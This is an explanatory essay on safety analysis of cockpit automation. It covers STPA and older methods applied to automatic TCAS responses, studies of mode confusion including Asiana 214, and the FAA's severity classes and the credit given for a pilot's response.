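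Pilots are supposed to follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts the controller. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of requirements from a European research programme, lists the response that TCAS II is designed for. The pilot starts to manoeuvre within five seconds, accelerates at 0.25 g and, for a "climb" or "descend" command, reaches 1,500 feet per minute. If the system changes the command, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to respond.

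### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction but kept descending, and the controller, who did not know about either command, repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided near Überlingen about 35 seconds after the systems' first commands, killing all 71 people on board.

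Maintenance that night had taken the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen out of service, and the controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. But both aircraft were serviceable, and their collision avoidance systems (TCAS) worked as designed. Germany's accident investigation bureau found in 2004 that the rules for responding to a TCAS advisory were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid.

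A fault tree could include the missing telephone lines and the missing warning, but the analyst might easily leave out the controller's instruction to descend, which would have been reasonable if the systems had not commanded the opposite a few seconds later. An analyst using STPA would routinely consider that instruction, because the method requires asking when each command would be dangerous to give.

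### The control structure before and after the transfer

When the pilot flies the advisory, the collision avoidance system sends commands only to the crew, as spoken words and as red and green zones on the vertical speed display. The pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and steers the needle into the green zone. The display gives feedback on the climb or descent, and the pilot monitoring can point out a mistake. The air traffic controller sends the crew instructions by radio and gets feedback from radar and the pilots' replies, but typically learns of an advisory only when a pilot reports it. A second crew, with the same equipment and perhaps a different controller, may be responding in the other aircraft.

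Airbus's automatic response adds a link from the collision avoidance system to the autopilot, while the air traffic controller is still linked only to the crew. A traffic advisory arms a special autopilot mode, and a resolution advisory engages it. The autopilot then aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the green zone, so that the pilots can see clearly that the aircraft is complying. When the conflict is over, it returns towards the altitude selected on the panel at 1,000 feet per minute. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can take over at any time. IFALPA, an international pilots' federation, likewise calls for a system that a pilot can either couple to the autopilot or fly by hand with guidance on the display, in *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

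The following unsafe control actions come from going through both structures with the four questions.

| Unsafe control action | Type | Pilot flies the advisory | Autopilot flies the advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot does not respond | Not given | Possible | Disappears |
| The pilot responds late | Too late | Possible | Disappears |
| The pilot keeps climbing or descending after the conflict is over | Too long | Possible | Disappears |
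| The pilot manoeuvres against the advisory | Dangerous when given | Possible | Remains, but the pilot has to override the autopilot |
| The pilot abandons the manoeuvre before the conflict is over | Too short | Possible | Remains, but the pilot has to override the autopilot |
| The air traffic controller orders the opposite manoeuvre | Dangerous when given | Possible | Remains |
| The pilot relies on an automatic response that does not engage | Not given | Impossible | New |
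| The autopilot is slow to follow a changed advisory | Too late | Impossible | New |
| The autopilot returns to a selected altitude that the controller has not cleared | Dangerous when given | Impossible | New |
| The pilot reverses the manoeuvre after an indication that the autopilot can't reach its target | Dangerous when given | Impossible | New |

Those three disappear only while the automatic mode is engaged. If a crew had already disconnected the autopilot to follow a controller's instruction to descend, as a crew in the Tupolev's position might, the aircraft would not respond to the advisory by itself. With the autopilot still on, it would climb unless the crew intervened, so a confused crew that did nothing would no longer be ignoring the advisory but following it.

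Aircraft of the same type differ, so a pilot could rely on an automatic response that the aircraft doesn't have. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, reports that in September 2021 the function was active on about a third of Airbus A330s and A320-family aircraft. A pilot may fly aircraft with and without it on the same day. The guide adds that the function is not yet available with ACAS Xa, a newer collision avoidance system, so an airline could lose it by upgrading. Airbus considers mixed fleets manageable because the crew check the display at the traffic advisory. The pilot flying says "TCAS blue" if the automatic mode has armed, and otherwise announces that they have control and prepares to fly by hand. The remaining causal scenario is that the pilot says "TCAS blue" out of habit, without looking.

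The autopilot's return to the selected altitude can be hazardous even if nobody made a mistake before the collision-avoidance advisory. Suppose a crew selects 35,000 feet on a controller's instruction, an advisory makes them climb instead, and the controller then assigns 35,000 feet to another aircraft. When the conflict ends, the autopilot starts descending towards 35,000 feet. Airbus's procedure relies on the pilot flying to choose a suitable mode or vertical speed in line with the controller's instructions, while the crew are still recovering from a surprise.

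Each entry leads to a constraint, and several of these constraints correspond to requirements from the SESAR Joint Undertaking. The equipment must show clearly if the automatic mode becomes unavailable before an advisory, and alert the crew if this happens during one. Its behaviour after the conflict must be predictable. The crew need training not to descend when the equipment indicates that the aircraft can't climb as fast as commanded. The engineers arrived at these requirements from simulations and an industry standard, without using STPA, so people who know the equipment well can evidently find such hazards by other means. STPA's advantage is that analysts ask the questions in a fixed order, which makes it harder to skip one.

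That order doesn't guarantee a complete list, because the four questions cover the ways a command can go wrong only for the commands and circumstances the analyst has thought of. For example, the table leaves out a crew that cruises with the collision avoidance system set to give traffic advisories only. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, found this setting on 696 of 122,068 airline flights over 14 days, and suspected that the crews had mostly selected it by mistake. The automatic response also gives crews a new reason to select this setting, because the SESAR requirements provide no other way to rule out an automatic manoeuvre in advance.

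### How well crews and autopilots follow advisories

Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using 12 months of radar recordings from the busy centre of European airspace that covered over nine million flight hours. By the industry's standard measure, crews were following 37.9 per cent of these advisories correctly after eight seconds and 55.1 per cent after 12.

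The eight-second figure understates how often pilots respond correctly. If an aircraft is flying level and receives a "descend" command, a pilot who reacts after five seconds and accelerates as expected needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required speed, and so fails the test by a tenth of a second despite doing everything right. By a second measure, which allows for reaction time and acceleration, 55.0 per cent of responses were correct after eight seconds. Another 31.4 per cent of crews were going the right way but too slowly or too gently. About 14 per cent did not respond, went the wrong way or responded too strongly. None of these figures is exact, because radar processing updates only every four seconds, but on either measure crews correctly followed no more than a third of "climb" and "descend" commands.

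The study did not look into the reasons. An autopilot would help if pilots are slow or imprecise, but it would help much less if they have decided that the advisory is wrong.

SESAR Joint Undertaking's 2011 *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* simulated what would happen if every aircraft with TCAS could respond to its advisories automatically. It expressed the results as a risk ratio, which is the collision risk with TCAS as a percentage of the risk without it. In the manual reference case, 20 per cent of crews ignored their advisories and the rest gave exactly the response TCAS is designed for.

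| Response | Crews who ignore or override advisories | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 20% | 32.3 |
| Automatic, after 4 seconds | 20% | 30.9 |
| Automatic, after 4 seconds | None | 12.5 |
| Automatic, after 5 seconds | 20% | 33.0 |
| Automatic, after 7 seconds | 20% | 38.6 |

(All the automatic responses in the table accelerate at a quarter of the strength of gravity.)

More than nine-tenths of the improvement from 32.3 to 12.5 comes from crews no longer opting out, and very little from the autopilot's faster start. The comparison understates the benefit of the autopilot's precision, because real crews who follow an advisory often do so weakly. An automatic response after five seconds was slightly worse than the manual one, although the system is also designed for a pilot to respond in five seconds. This is probably because the simulated autopilot took five seconds to respond to every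 command, while the simulated pilots took only 2.5 seconds to respond to a changed one. A designer who copied only the pilot's initial reaction time would have made the system slightly less safe without any part failing.

There is less evidence from service. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91 per cent of resolution advisories. This figure comes from the manufacturer and measures how often crews accept the function, not how much separation they achieved. It is still encouraging, because much of the simulated benefit depends on crews not intervening.

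In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs. An automatic response raised full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the share of time for which pilots complied with a "crossing climb", a command to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. This manoeuvre can look as if it leads straight into the other aircraft, so pilots may have overridden the autopilot when its action seemed most wrong. If so, crews do not opt out at random, and an overall acceptance rate of 91 per cent could include a much lower rate for the most alarming manoeuvres.

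STPA can't produce any of these numbers. An STPA list gives "the pilot does not respond" and "the pilot responds late" one line each, even though the simulation suggests that one matters far more than the other. This is a limitation for anyone who has to meet a regulator's probability target. Leveson answers that nobody can put a trustworthy probability on a design error or a misunderstanding, and that a calculation that leaves them out can make a system look safer than it is. She has a point, but the advisory example shows that rough numbers can still be useful. The 20 per cent used in the simulation was an assumption, but it is not far from the roughly 14 per cent in the radar data.

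### Comparisons with the older methods

Elizebeth and colleagues review studies that applied STPA and an older method to the same system. They report that in many comparisons, STPA identified every cause the older methods did and others besides, particularly in software and system design. In a study of a forward collision avoidance system, however, STPA found more hazards from software errors while FMEA found more from component failures, so the two methods complemented each other.

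The mixed result is more believable as a general rule. FMEA makes the analyst go through every part, so it ought to be better at finding parts that break. Counting hazards is also a weak test, because one analyst may list three hazards where another lists the same problem as one. People who compare the methods often know STPA well and want it to succeed. A stronger test would give equally experienced teams the same design and the same amount of time, then check their lists against what later went wrong in service.

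Elizebeth and colleagues cite a joint evaluation by experts from organisations including NASA, the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, which concluded that STPA finds interactions and scenarios that current practice does not. When a task moves from a pilot to automation, an analyst can sensibly use STPA to find these interactions and keep using fault trees to calculate how often equipment will fail.

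### When each command is safe by itself

At Überlingen, the danger arose because both aircraft descended; either could have descended safely if the other had climbed or stayed level. Standard STPA can express this hazard by including the other aircraft's descent in the context of the command, but the analyst has to think of including it.

Leveson's group at MIT worked on this problem for NASA from 2021 to 2024. According to Neogi and colleagues, the group first described how several agents can share control. Its framework covers seven aspects of structure, such as who exchanges information with whom, and nine kinds of interaction, including shared authority, transfer of authority and agents joining or leaving the team. The group then examined 101 interactions in aerospace systems. Designs not yet in service tended to involve more of the nine kinds than those already flying. The researchers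 found most of these systems while reading about teaming, so the sample doesn't represent aviation as a whole, but the difference suggests that this kind of analysis will become more important.

The resulting method, STPA-Teaming, adds the nine kinds of interaction to the control structure and searches for unsafe combinations of commands. It looks for gaps, where no agent acts, overlaps, where several do, and problems with transfers and mismatches of authority. The collision-avoidance example contains several of these:

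- Gap: the pilot expects the autopilot to respond, but the automatic mode has not engaged.
- Overlap: the air traffic controller and the collision avoidance system both command the aircraft's vertical path.
- Transfer: the conflict ends, and the autopilot heads for an altitude that the pilot selected before it began.

The number of possible command combinations grows quickly as agents are added. Two aircraft that can each climb, descend or stay level have nine combinations. Five agents with four possible commands each have 1,024, even ignoring timing. The MIT group therefore uses an algorithm that groups similar commands, then examines the dangerous groups in detail. Analysts still rely on rules of thumb to find the causes, and the researchers want a general template for the control structure to make that step easier.

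Engineers can use software to prove that a model of a system meets its safety requirements, but the proof is of little use if the model leaves out a dangerous scenario. STPA+, a method from a team at Iowa State University, looks for omissions in the safety constraints, process models and controller designs before the proof begins. This reduces the chance of proving the wrong thing, but like a fault tree or an FMEA, STPA+ can't show that nothing is missing.

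### Long lists for air taxis

Elizebeth and colleagues applied STPA to electric air taxis flying between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome. They analysed the flights and the dealings between organisations that preceded them, and found 317 unsafe control actions. They selected 110 as high priority and traced those to 377 causal factors, from which they wrote 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, they had 124 high-priority requirements, 56 of which pointed to gaps in existing regulations, policies or procedures.

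*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team made its selection from 318 unsafe control actions (the companion paper counts 317). In one example, an aerodrome tells an air taxi to hold for too long as it approaches the landing pad with little charge left. A helicopter pilot would recognise the problem, but an air taxi's battery may leave much less time to notice it. The instruction is routine, and the aircraft can run out of power without any fault in the aircraft or the radio.

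The ranking combines the severity of the worst loss the action could cause, where the agent giving the command sits in the control structure, and scores from experts. The experts consider, among other things, how easily someone would detect the problem and how likely it is, which brings back a rough form of probability. Because experts' scores vary, the team also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly varied scores, to see how sensitive the ranking was to them.

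This is a practical answer to the complaint that STPA produces more than anyone can use. It also makes the analyst's judgement easier to inspect, though the results still depend on that judgement. Randomly varying the scores shows what happens if experts disagree a little, but it can't correct a mistake they all share. The severity scale includes commercial losses as well as injuries. Complete loss of customers' confidence scores 16 points out of 20, while minor injuries score 10, so a safety regulator might reasonably want separate lists for the two kinds of loss.

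Stopping the analysis early also has a drawback, because an interaction that looks minor in the third step may turn out in the fourth to share a cause with a serious one. El Badaoui and colleagues did not trace the causes of the roughly 200 unsafe control actions outside the high-priority group, although they write that all of them are relevant. For a single transferred task, such as flying an advisory, the list of unsafe control actions is usually short enough to analyse in full.

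### FRAM, an alternative that starts from ordinary work

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) begins with normal work rather than unsafe commands. The analyst describes the activities that make up the work and asks how much each one varies from day to day. Every activity has six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions that must hold first, the resources it uses, the time available and whatever controls it. For a pilot responding to an advisory, the input is the spoken command, the time available is five seconds, the control is the airline's procedure and the output is a new vertical speed.

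The analyst then connects the activities and looks for places where ordinary variations could reinforce each other, an effect called "resonance". Controllers notice conflicts slightly earlier on some nights than on others. Crews sometimes act on an instruction at once and sometimes discuss it. At Überlingen, the instruction to descend came seven seconds before the advisories. If it had come much earlier, the aircraft might have separated without any advisory, and if it had come later, the Tupolev's crew might already have been climbing.

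FRAM suits planners who have good observations of normal flights, because it can use details that a list of wrong commands would leave out. But it gives no probabilities, depends heavily on the analyst's judgement and has nothing like STPA's four questions, which analysts can use to check that they have covered a command. Its results are also harder to turn into a specification. For example, a FRAM analyst might notice that crews often discuss an instruction before acting on it. An STPA analyst could treat that habit as a causal scenario and require the equipment to show, before the five seconds run out, whether the autopilot is already responding.

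## Modelling how pilot and automation can misread each other

In STPA, one kind of causal scenario is an agent giving a bad command because it misunderstands the situation. Pilots can misunderstand the automation as well as the weather or terrain. An analyst can search for misunderstandings of the automation by writing down what it does and what the pilot expects it to do, then comparing the two.

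### Modes and surprises

A mode is a setting that determines how the automation behaves and what a pilot's command means. On early Airbus A320s, pilots used the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. "-3.3" meant a normal approach angle of 3.3 degrees, while "-33" in the other mode meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, nearly four times as fast. French investigators considered such a mix-up a likely explanation for a 1992 crash near Strasbourg that killed 87 people.

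The autopilot also changes modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. Short labels on the main flight display show which modes are active. According to Johnson, a modern system can have hundreds of modes, some of which behave only slightly differently. Mode confusion is a common cause of what researchers call automation surprises, when the equipment does something its operator didn't expect.

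Pilots can fail to notice that the automation is in the wrong mode, even while they are watching the approach. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) had 12 airline pilots fly simulated approaches using the flight path angle mode. During one approach, an experimenter secretly switched to the vertical speed mode, and the aircraft began to descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect this before the aircraft was well off its intended path.

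Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, combined three studies of pilots who flew or were learning to fly the Boeing 737-300. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. These pilots described surprises that included 28 cases of a mode changing without a command. Most often, the autopilot had stopped holding a selected rate of climb or descent because that rate was taking the aircraft's speed out of range. The researchers also watched ten crews in training. The crews soon learned the standard procedures, but even in the last sessions many had trouble explaining or predicting what the automation did in unusual situations.

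For the third study, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience of highly automated airliners, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but unusual situations exposed many errors:

- Sixteen pilots left out a necessary step when asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle (the equipment that moves the thrust levers) would push the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnected it.
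- Seven pilots knew no way to leave the automatic approach mode once it was following the radio beams to the runway. Only three knew all three ways.
- Some pilots took several minutes to notice that the signal guiding their descent had failed, although they were looking at the display from which its indications had disappeared.
- Five of the six trainees, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots, entered a new target at least once and forgot to engage the mode that would use it.

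One pilot commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

These numbers don't show how often such errors occur in service, because the researchers chose situations that earlier pilots had found difficult, and several of the errors were wrong answers to questions rather than wrong actions. The results do show that experience on the aircraft helped with some problems, such as forgetting to engage a mode, but not with others. Many experienced pilots had never encountered the situations that would have corrected their misunderstandings.

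### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco in clear weather. The radio beam that normally guides the descent was out of service because of construction at the runway. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the 777, and an instructor served as the pilot monitoring.

The aircraft was too high, and at about 1,600 feet the pilot flying selected "flight level change" mode, apparently to descend faster. But the altitude set on the panel was 3,000 feet, in case the crew had to abandon the landing, so the automation started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then went into "hold", a mode that leaves the levers where they are.

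Johnson describes how, on the Boeing 747-400, flight level change keeps the thrust at idle during a descent and relies on the autopilot to control the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The 777 works in a similar way. Once the pilot had disconnected the autopilot, no equipment was controlling the speed, although the autothrottle was still switched on. The pilot flying later told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to add power before the aircraft became too slow. It would have done so in some other modes.

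The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103. The crew tried to abandon the landing below 100 feet, when it was too late to climb away, and the tail struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2014 that the crew had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and abandoned the landing too late. It listed the automation's complexity and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training as contributing factors. Mode confusion was therefore only part of the cause. Both pilots' displays showed the falling speed, and noticing it in time would have saved the aircraft even if nobody had understood why it was falling.

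### Comparing two state machines

A state machine describes a system as a set of possible states and rules for moving between them. A simple lamp has two states, on and off, and pressing the switch moves it from one to the other. The modes of an autopilot fit this form well.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposes describing the automation as one state machine and the pilot's understanding of it as another. A program called a model checker then feeds the same events to both and looks for a state in which they disagree. It tries every possible event in every state it can reach, so for a small model it covers all possible sequences of events.

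Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was climbing from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain had set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed altitude capture, the function that levels the aircraft off. Shortly after 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to capture mode, which flies a smooth curve to the selected altitude. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to increase the rate of climb, which returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The captain intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

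To model this, Rushby needed only two facts about the autopilot: which of four modes controls the climb, and whether the capture is armed. The rules are short:

- Pressing the capture button arms the capture, or disarms it if it is already armed.
- Selecting a climb mode or altitude hold changes the mode but not the arming.
- When the aircraft gets near the selected altitude with the capture armed, the autopilot enters the capture mode and disarms the capture.
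- When the aircraft reaches the altitude, the autopilot switches from the capture mode to altitude hold.

In the pilot's simpler model, pressing the button makes the aircraft level off at the selected altitude, and this remains true until the aircraft gets there or the pilot presses the button again. The real aircraft will level off if the capture is armed or the autopilot is already in the capture mode. The model checker searched for a state in which the pilot's belief differs from this condition and found one after three events.

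| Event | Autopilot mode | Capture armed | Aircraft will level off | Pilot believes it will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| The pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft gets near the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |

The pilot's simpler model of the automation does no harm until the aircraft nears the target altitude. Before then, the pilot can change the rate of climb as often as necessary and the aircraft will still level off. After that point, changing the rate of climb cancels the level-off, and the only warning is that a label on the display goes blank.

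The search took a quarter of a second on a computer from the 1990s, so Rushby could test repairs quickly. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer, who had analysed the same incident by hand, had suggested keeping the capture armed until the autopilot holds the selected altitude. This fixed the original problem, but the model checker found a new one. If a pilot paused the climb at 3,000 feet by selecting altitude hold, the autopilot would disarm the capture, and the aircraft could later climb through 5,000 feet. Rushby changed the rule so that a pause no longer disarmed the capture. The model checker then found that a pilot who pressed the button during the capture mode would wrongly believe the level-off was cancelled.

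Rushby removed this last disagreement by making the button do nothing in the capture mode, and the model checker then reported no errors. But the new rule also stops the press from changing the modelled pilot's belief, as if the pilot knew the button had no effect. A real pilot who pressed it to cancel the level-off would still be surprised, so the model checker found no errors partly because the modelled pilot was better informed. Rushby chose this fix for simplicity and wrote that the best solution was not obvious.

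Rushby also modelled forgetting by adding an event that flips the pilot's belief at random, then added a light that shows whether the capture is armed. If the pilot checks the light before every action, the model checker finds no surprises after any of those actions. The captain in the simulator turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon to read any light, but the repaired mode logic would have helped.

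An analyst could treat the 777's autothrottle the same way. The autothrottle protects the speed only when it is on and not in hold, but the pilot believes it does so whenever it is on. Selecting flight level change and pulling the levers back would be enough to expose the difference. Someone would have to think of comparing beliefs about speed protection, but this is easier than thinking of the exact sequence that removes it. In 2010, during certification of the Boeing 787, an FAA test pilot encountered and questioned similar behaviour in flight. A search could find such behaviour on the ground, before the design is fixed.

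Rushby knew of the MD-88 problem in advance and did not check the model against the real autopilot, so the example demonstrates the method but does not test it. The two additional problems are better evidence because Leveson and Palmer had not reported them. The same comparison can also be useful outside design. An airline could turn its training manual into a state machine and check it against the aircraft, or check a pilot's understanding of one aircraft type against another type the pilot is about to fly.

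### Petri nets and a test with pilots

Rushby's method requires an analyst to guess what pilots believe. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) instead assumes that the pilot knows how the autopilot works but may miss a change of mode.

A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each move, called a transition, can happen only when every place leading to it holds a token. In this model, one token marks the autopilot's actual state and another marks the state the pilot thinks it is in. When the pilot presses a button, both tokens move together. When the autopilot changes mode and the pilot doesn't notice, only the autopilot's token moves. Any later transition that needs both tokens in their old places is blocked. Analysts can search the net for such blocked transitions without listing every possible misunderstanding.

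The researchers designed an autopilot based on existing ones and found three automatic changes that would block a transition. They built all three into a 15-minute simulator flight for ten light-aircraft pilots. The pilots had studied the autopilot's logic and practised recovering from each situation, and they knew the purpose of the experiment.

| Situation | What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Pilots who handled it correctly |
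|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off below another aircraft, close to maximum speed | Climbed at 1,000 feet per minute to avoid going too fast | 9 | 1 |
| Levelling off at 11,000 feet after a gust had briefly made the aircraft too fast | Had disconnected, with its usual warning suppressed by the overspeed alarm | 10 | 7 |
| Descending close to maximum speed | Stopped the descent | 9 | 1 |

In the first situation, seven or eight of the nine pilots did not notice the climb (the paper's table and abstract differ). They were busy entering instructions from the controller. In the second, all ten noticed because they were already watching the altimeter as they approached 11,000 feet, but they took 3 to 37 seconds to do anything useful. Nearly all noticed the third problem too, but only one said he had understood it. The others thought the autopilot had failed.

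The Petri net did not predict these differences, because it marked all three changes as the same kind of conflict. It identified places where a pilot could lose track, but the experiment was needed to find out how bad the consequences were. The experiment can't show how well the method separates confusing changes from harmless ones, because the researchers did not test any automatic changes that the model classified as safe. They also always presented the situations in the same order, and airline pilots might have done better. Still, the pilots had practised recovering from exactly these situations shortly beforehand, so knowing how the autopilot worked did not ensure that they would notice what it was doing.

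### Simulating who checks what, and when

Whether the pilots noticed a change depended heavily on what else they were doing, and neither state machines nor Petri nets of this kind include that. Work Models that Compute (WMC), the simulation framework in Johnson's report, adds time and workload. The analyst lists the actions a flight requires and the information each one uses or changes. For example, "control airspeed" uses the current airspeed and changes it. The analyst then assigns each action to a pilot or a machine, and the program simulates the flight moment by moment.

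For each mismatch between authority and responsibility, the program gives the pilot an extra monitoring task, which takes a measurable amount of time. Johnson's team tested its four divisions of the work on four versions of an arrival: a normal one and others with a late descent, a change of route or an unexpected tailwind. They also varied how thoroughly the pilot monitored and how many tasks the pilot could handle at once, which gave 144 combinations. Few projects could test that many with real crews.

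Amy Pritchett, who had worked on that project, later led a group at Penn State that used WMC to study monitoring. Neogi and colleagues describe the group's case study, a service that delivers cookies using small remotely piloted drones. In one simulated day, five drones flew 60 flights. One drone had a degraded battery and, unless somebody noticed, would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The researchers varied who had which information, when the checks took place and how extensive they were.

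No arrangement detected the bad battery every time without raising false alarms. Accuracy varied significantly with how information was spread across the team and when the check took place. More monitoring also meant more work and more communication between team members, and busy team members postponed checks until they were too late to be useful. Pritchett's group points out that people quickly notice when someone delays an ordinary task, but a missed check usually has no visible effect while things are going well. Airlines deal with this by making monitoring an explicit duty, and new operations may need something similar.

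The point about timing also applies to a cockpit, although the drones differ greatly from an airliner and the simulated agents follow rules that the researchers wrote. As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft on approach loses one knot every second. A pilot who checks the speed every ten seconds will find it at most ten knots low. If a radio call and a checklist delay the next check by 20 seconds, the aircraft may be 30 knots too slow, close to the speed lost at San Francisco. Assigning the pilot to monitor speed provides little protection if the pilot has no time to do it at the right moment.

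### Proving that a pilot and an autonomous co-pilot are safe together

Between 2021 and 2023, Collins Aerospace led a NASA project that treated a human pilot and an autonomous co-pilot as one team and tried to prove that the team would behave safely. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis describes the project's two scenarios, an unreliable sensor and an aborted landing. The aircraft was the AW609, a tilt-rotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane.

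The engineers first specified the roles of the pilot and the co-pilot and how they interact. They used assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of a system has a contract to behave in a certain way if certain assumptions hold. In a hypothetical example, the co-pilot's contract might guarantee a warning within one second if two position sensors disagree, and the pilot's might guarantee a decision within five seconds of the warning. If the aircraft can safely fly for ten seconds with a bad sensor, the two contracts together are enough to ensure a decision in time. Software checks this logic for the whole team.

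A contract is useful only if the real co-pilot follows it. The team wrote a prototype co-pilot, translated its program into a form that a model checker could analyse, and proved selected safety properties. They later added a function that learned how large a sensor error had to be before a particular pilot wanted a warning, and proved each requirement again. The proofs therefore covered the co-pilot's software as well as the division of work.

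A human pilot has no program that can be translated in the same way. The project assumed an airline transport pilot rated for this kind of aircraft, and represented the pilot by the role in the specification. The engineers also examined the effect of a late response by the pilot, treating it as a fault, like a failed component. This is a sensible way to include human limits, but someone has to define each fault, so a model that includes late responses does not automatically include a pilot who promptly switches off the wrong sensor. The engineers trained the warning function with scripted pilot responses, which are more consistent than a real person's.

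A proof of this kind covers only the pilot that the engineers modelled. Suppose they had modelled the 777 approach with a pilot who adds power within five seconds whenever the speed falls five knots below the target. They could have proved that the aircraft would never become dangerously slow, whatever mode the autothrottle was in. The proof would have been correct, but it would not have covered the crew of Flight 214, who took longer than that to add power. It would still have been useful, because engineers would have known that the design depended on those five seconds and could have measured how long pilots take to respond in a simulator with the autothrottle in hold.

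## Calculating risk when the pilot is the assumed backup

When manufacturers show a regulator that an airliner's equipment is safe, they also have to assume how pilots will respond to failures. They estimate how often each dangerous failure will happen and compare that estimate with a limit. The limit depends on how much harm the failure would do, which often depends on what the pilot does next.

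### Severity classes and probability targets

A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures or errors on the aircraft and people. "The aircraft can't brake on landing" is a failure condition, whichever part broke. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can comply with the main US rule on airliner systems, sorts failure conditions into five classes.

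| Class | Effect on safety | Effect on the pilots | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | So much work or distress that nobody can rely on them to do their tasks fully or accurately | 1 in 10 million |
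| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 1 in a billion |

The limits are averages over all the hours that aircraft of one type fly. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 9 per cent chance of happening at least once in that time.

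Regulators originally derived the strictest limit on system failures from accident records. These suggested that there was about one serious accident per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The calculation did not include pilots' errors. When equipment takes over a task, the limits cover its failures, but the calculation does not account for the loss of the pilot's checks.

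Apart from the probability limits, a system must be designed so that no single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA regards the calculations as a supplement to engineering judgement, partly because data on failure rates are imprecise. Meeting the limit may not be enough by itself, and a calculated probability up to three times the limit can still pass in the two most severe classes.

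The severity class also determines how closely engineers examine a failure condition. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed safety analysis. For a major condition, a review of the design and a good record with similar equipment may be enough. If engineers choose too mild a class, they may never do the analysis that would have exposed the mistake.

### Credit for the pilot's response

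A manufacturer can put a failure condition in a milder class if the pilots would notice the failure and limit its effects. The FAA asks the manufacturer to check first that the equipment gives the indication the pilots need, that the pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The pilots' response must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks. Pilots, engineers and human factors specialists review these points, and in complicated cases the manufacturer may have to confirm them in a simulator or in flight.

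If the response passes, the manufacturer can assume that pilots will carry it out successfully. The FAA does not ask how often pilots would respond incorrectly, because, like Leveson, it considers such probabilities impossible to quantify at present. But leaving this probability out has the same effect on the calculation as assuming that pilots always succeed.

Suppose a failure would destroy the aircraft if the pilots did nothing, but would only give them significantly more work if they responded correctly. The first outcome is classed as catastrophic and the second as major, so crediting the pilots with the correct response raises the permitted failure rate from one in a billion to one in 100,000 per hour, a factor of 10,000. To keep the rate of lost aircraft at one in a billion per hour, pilots would have to respond correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, but nobody has to show that they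 do.

The guidance partly protects against this. It says that a pilot's action should not replace proper design, and it asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew act late or not at all.

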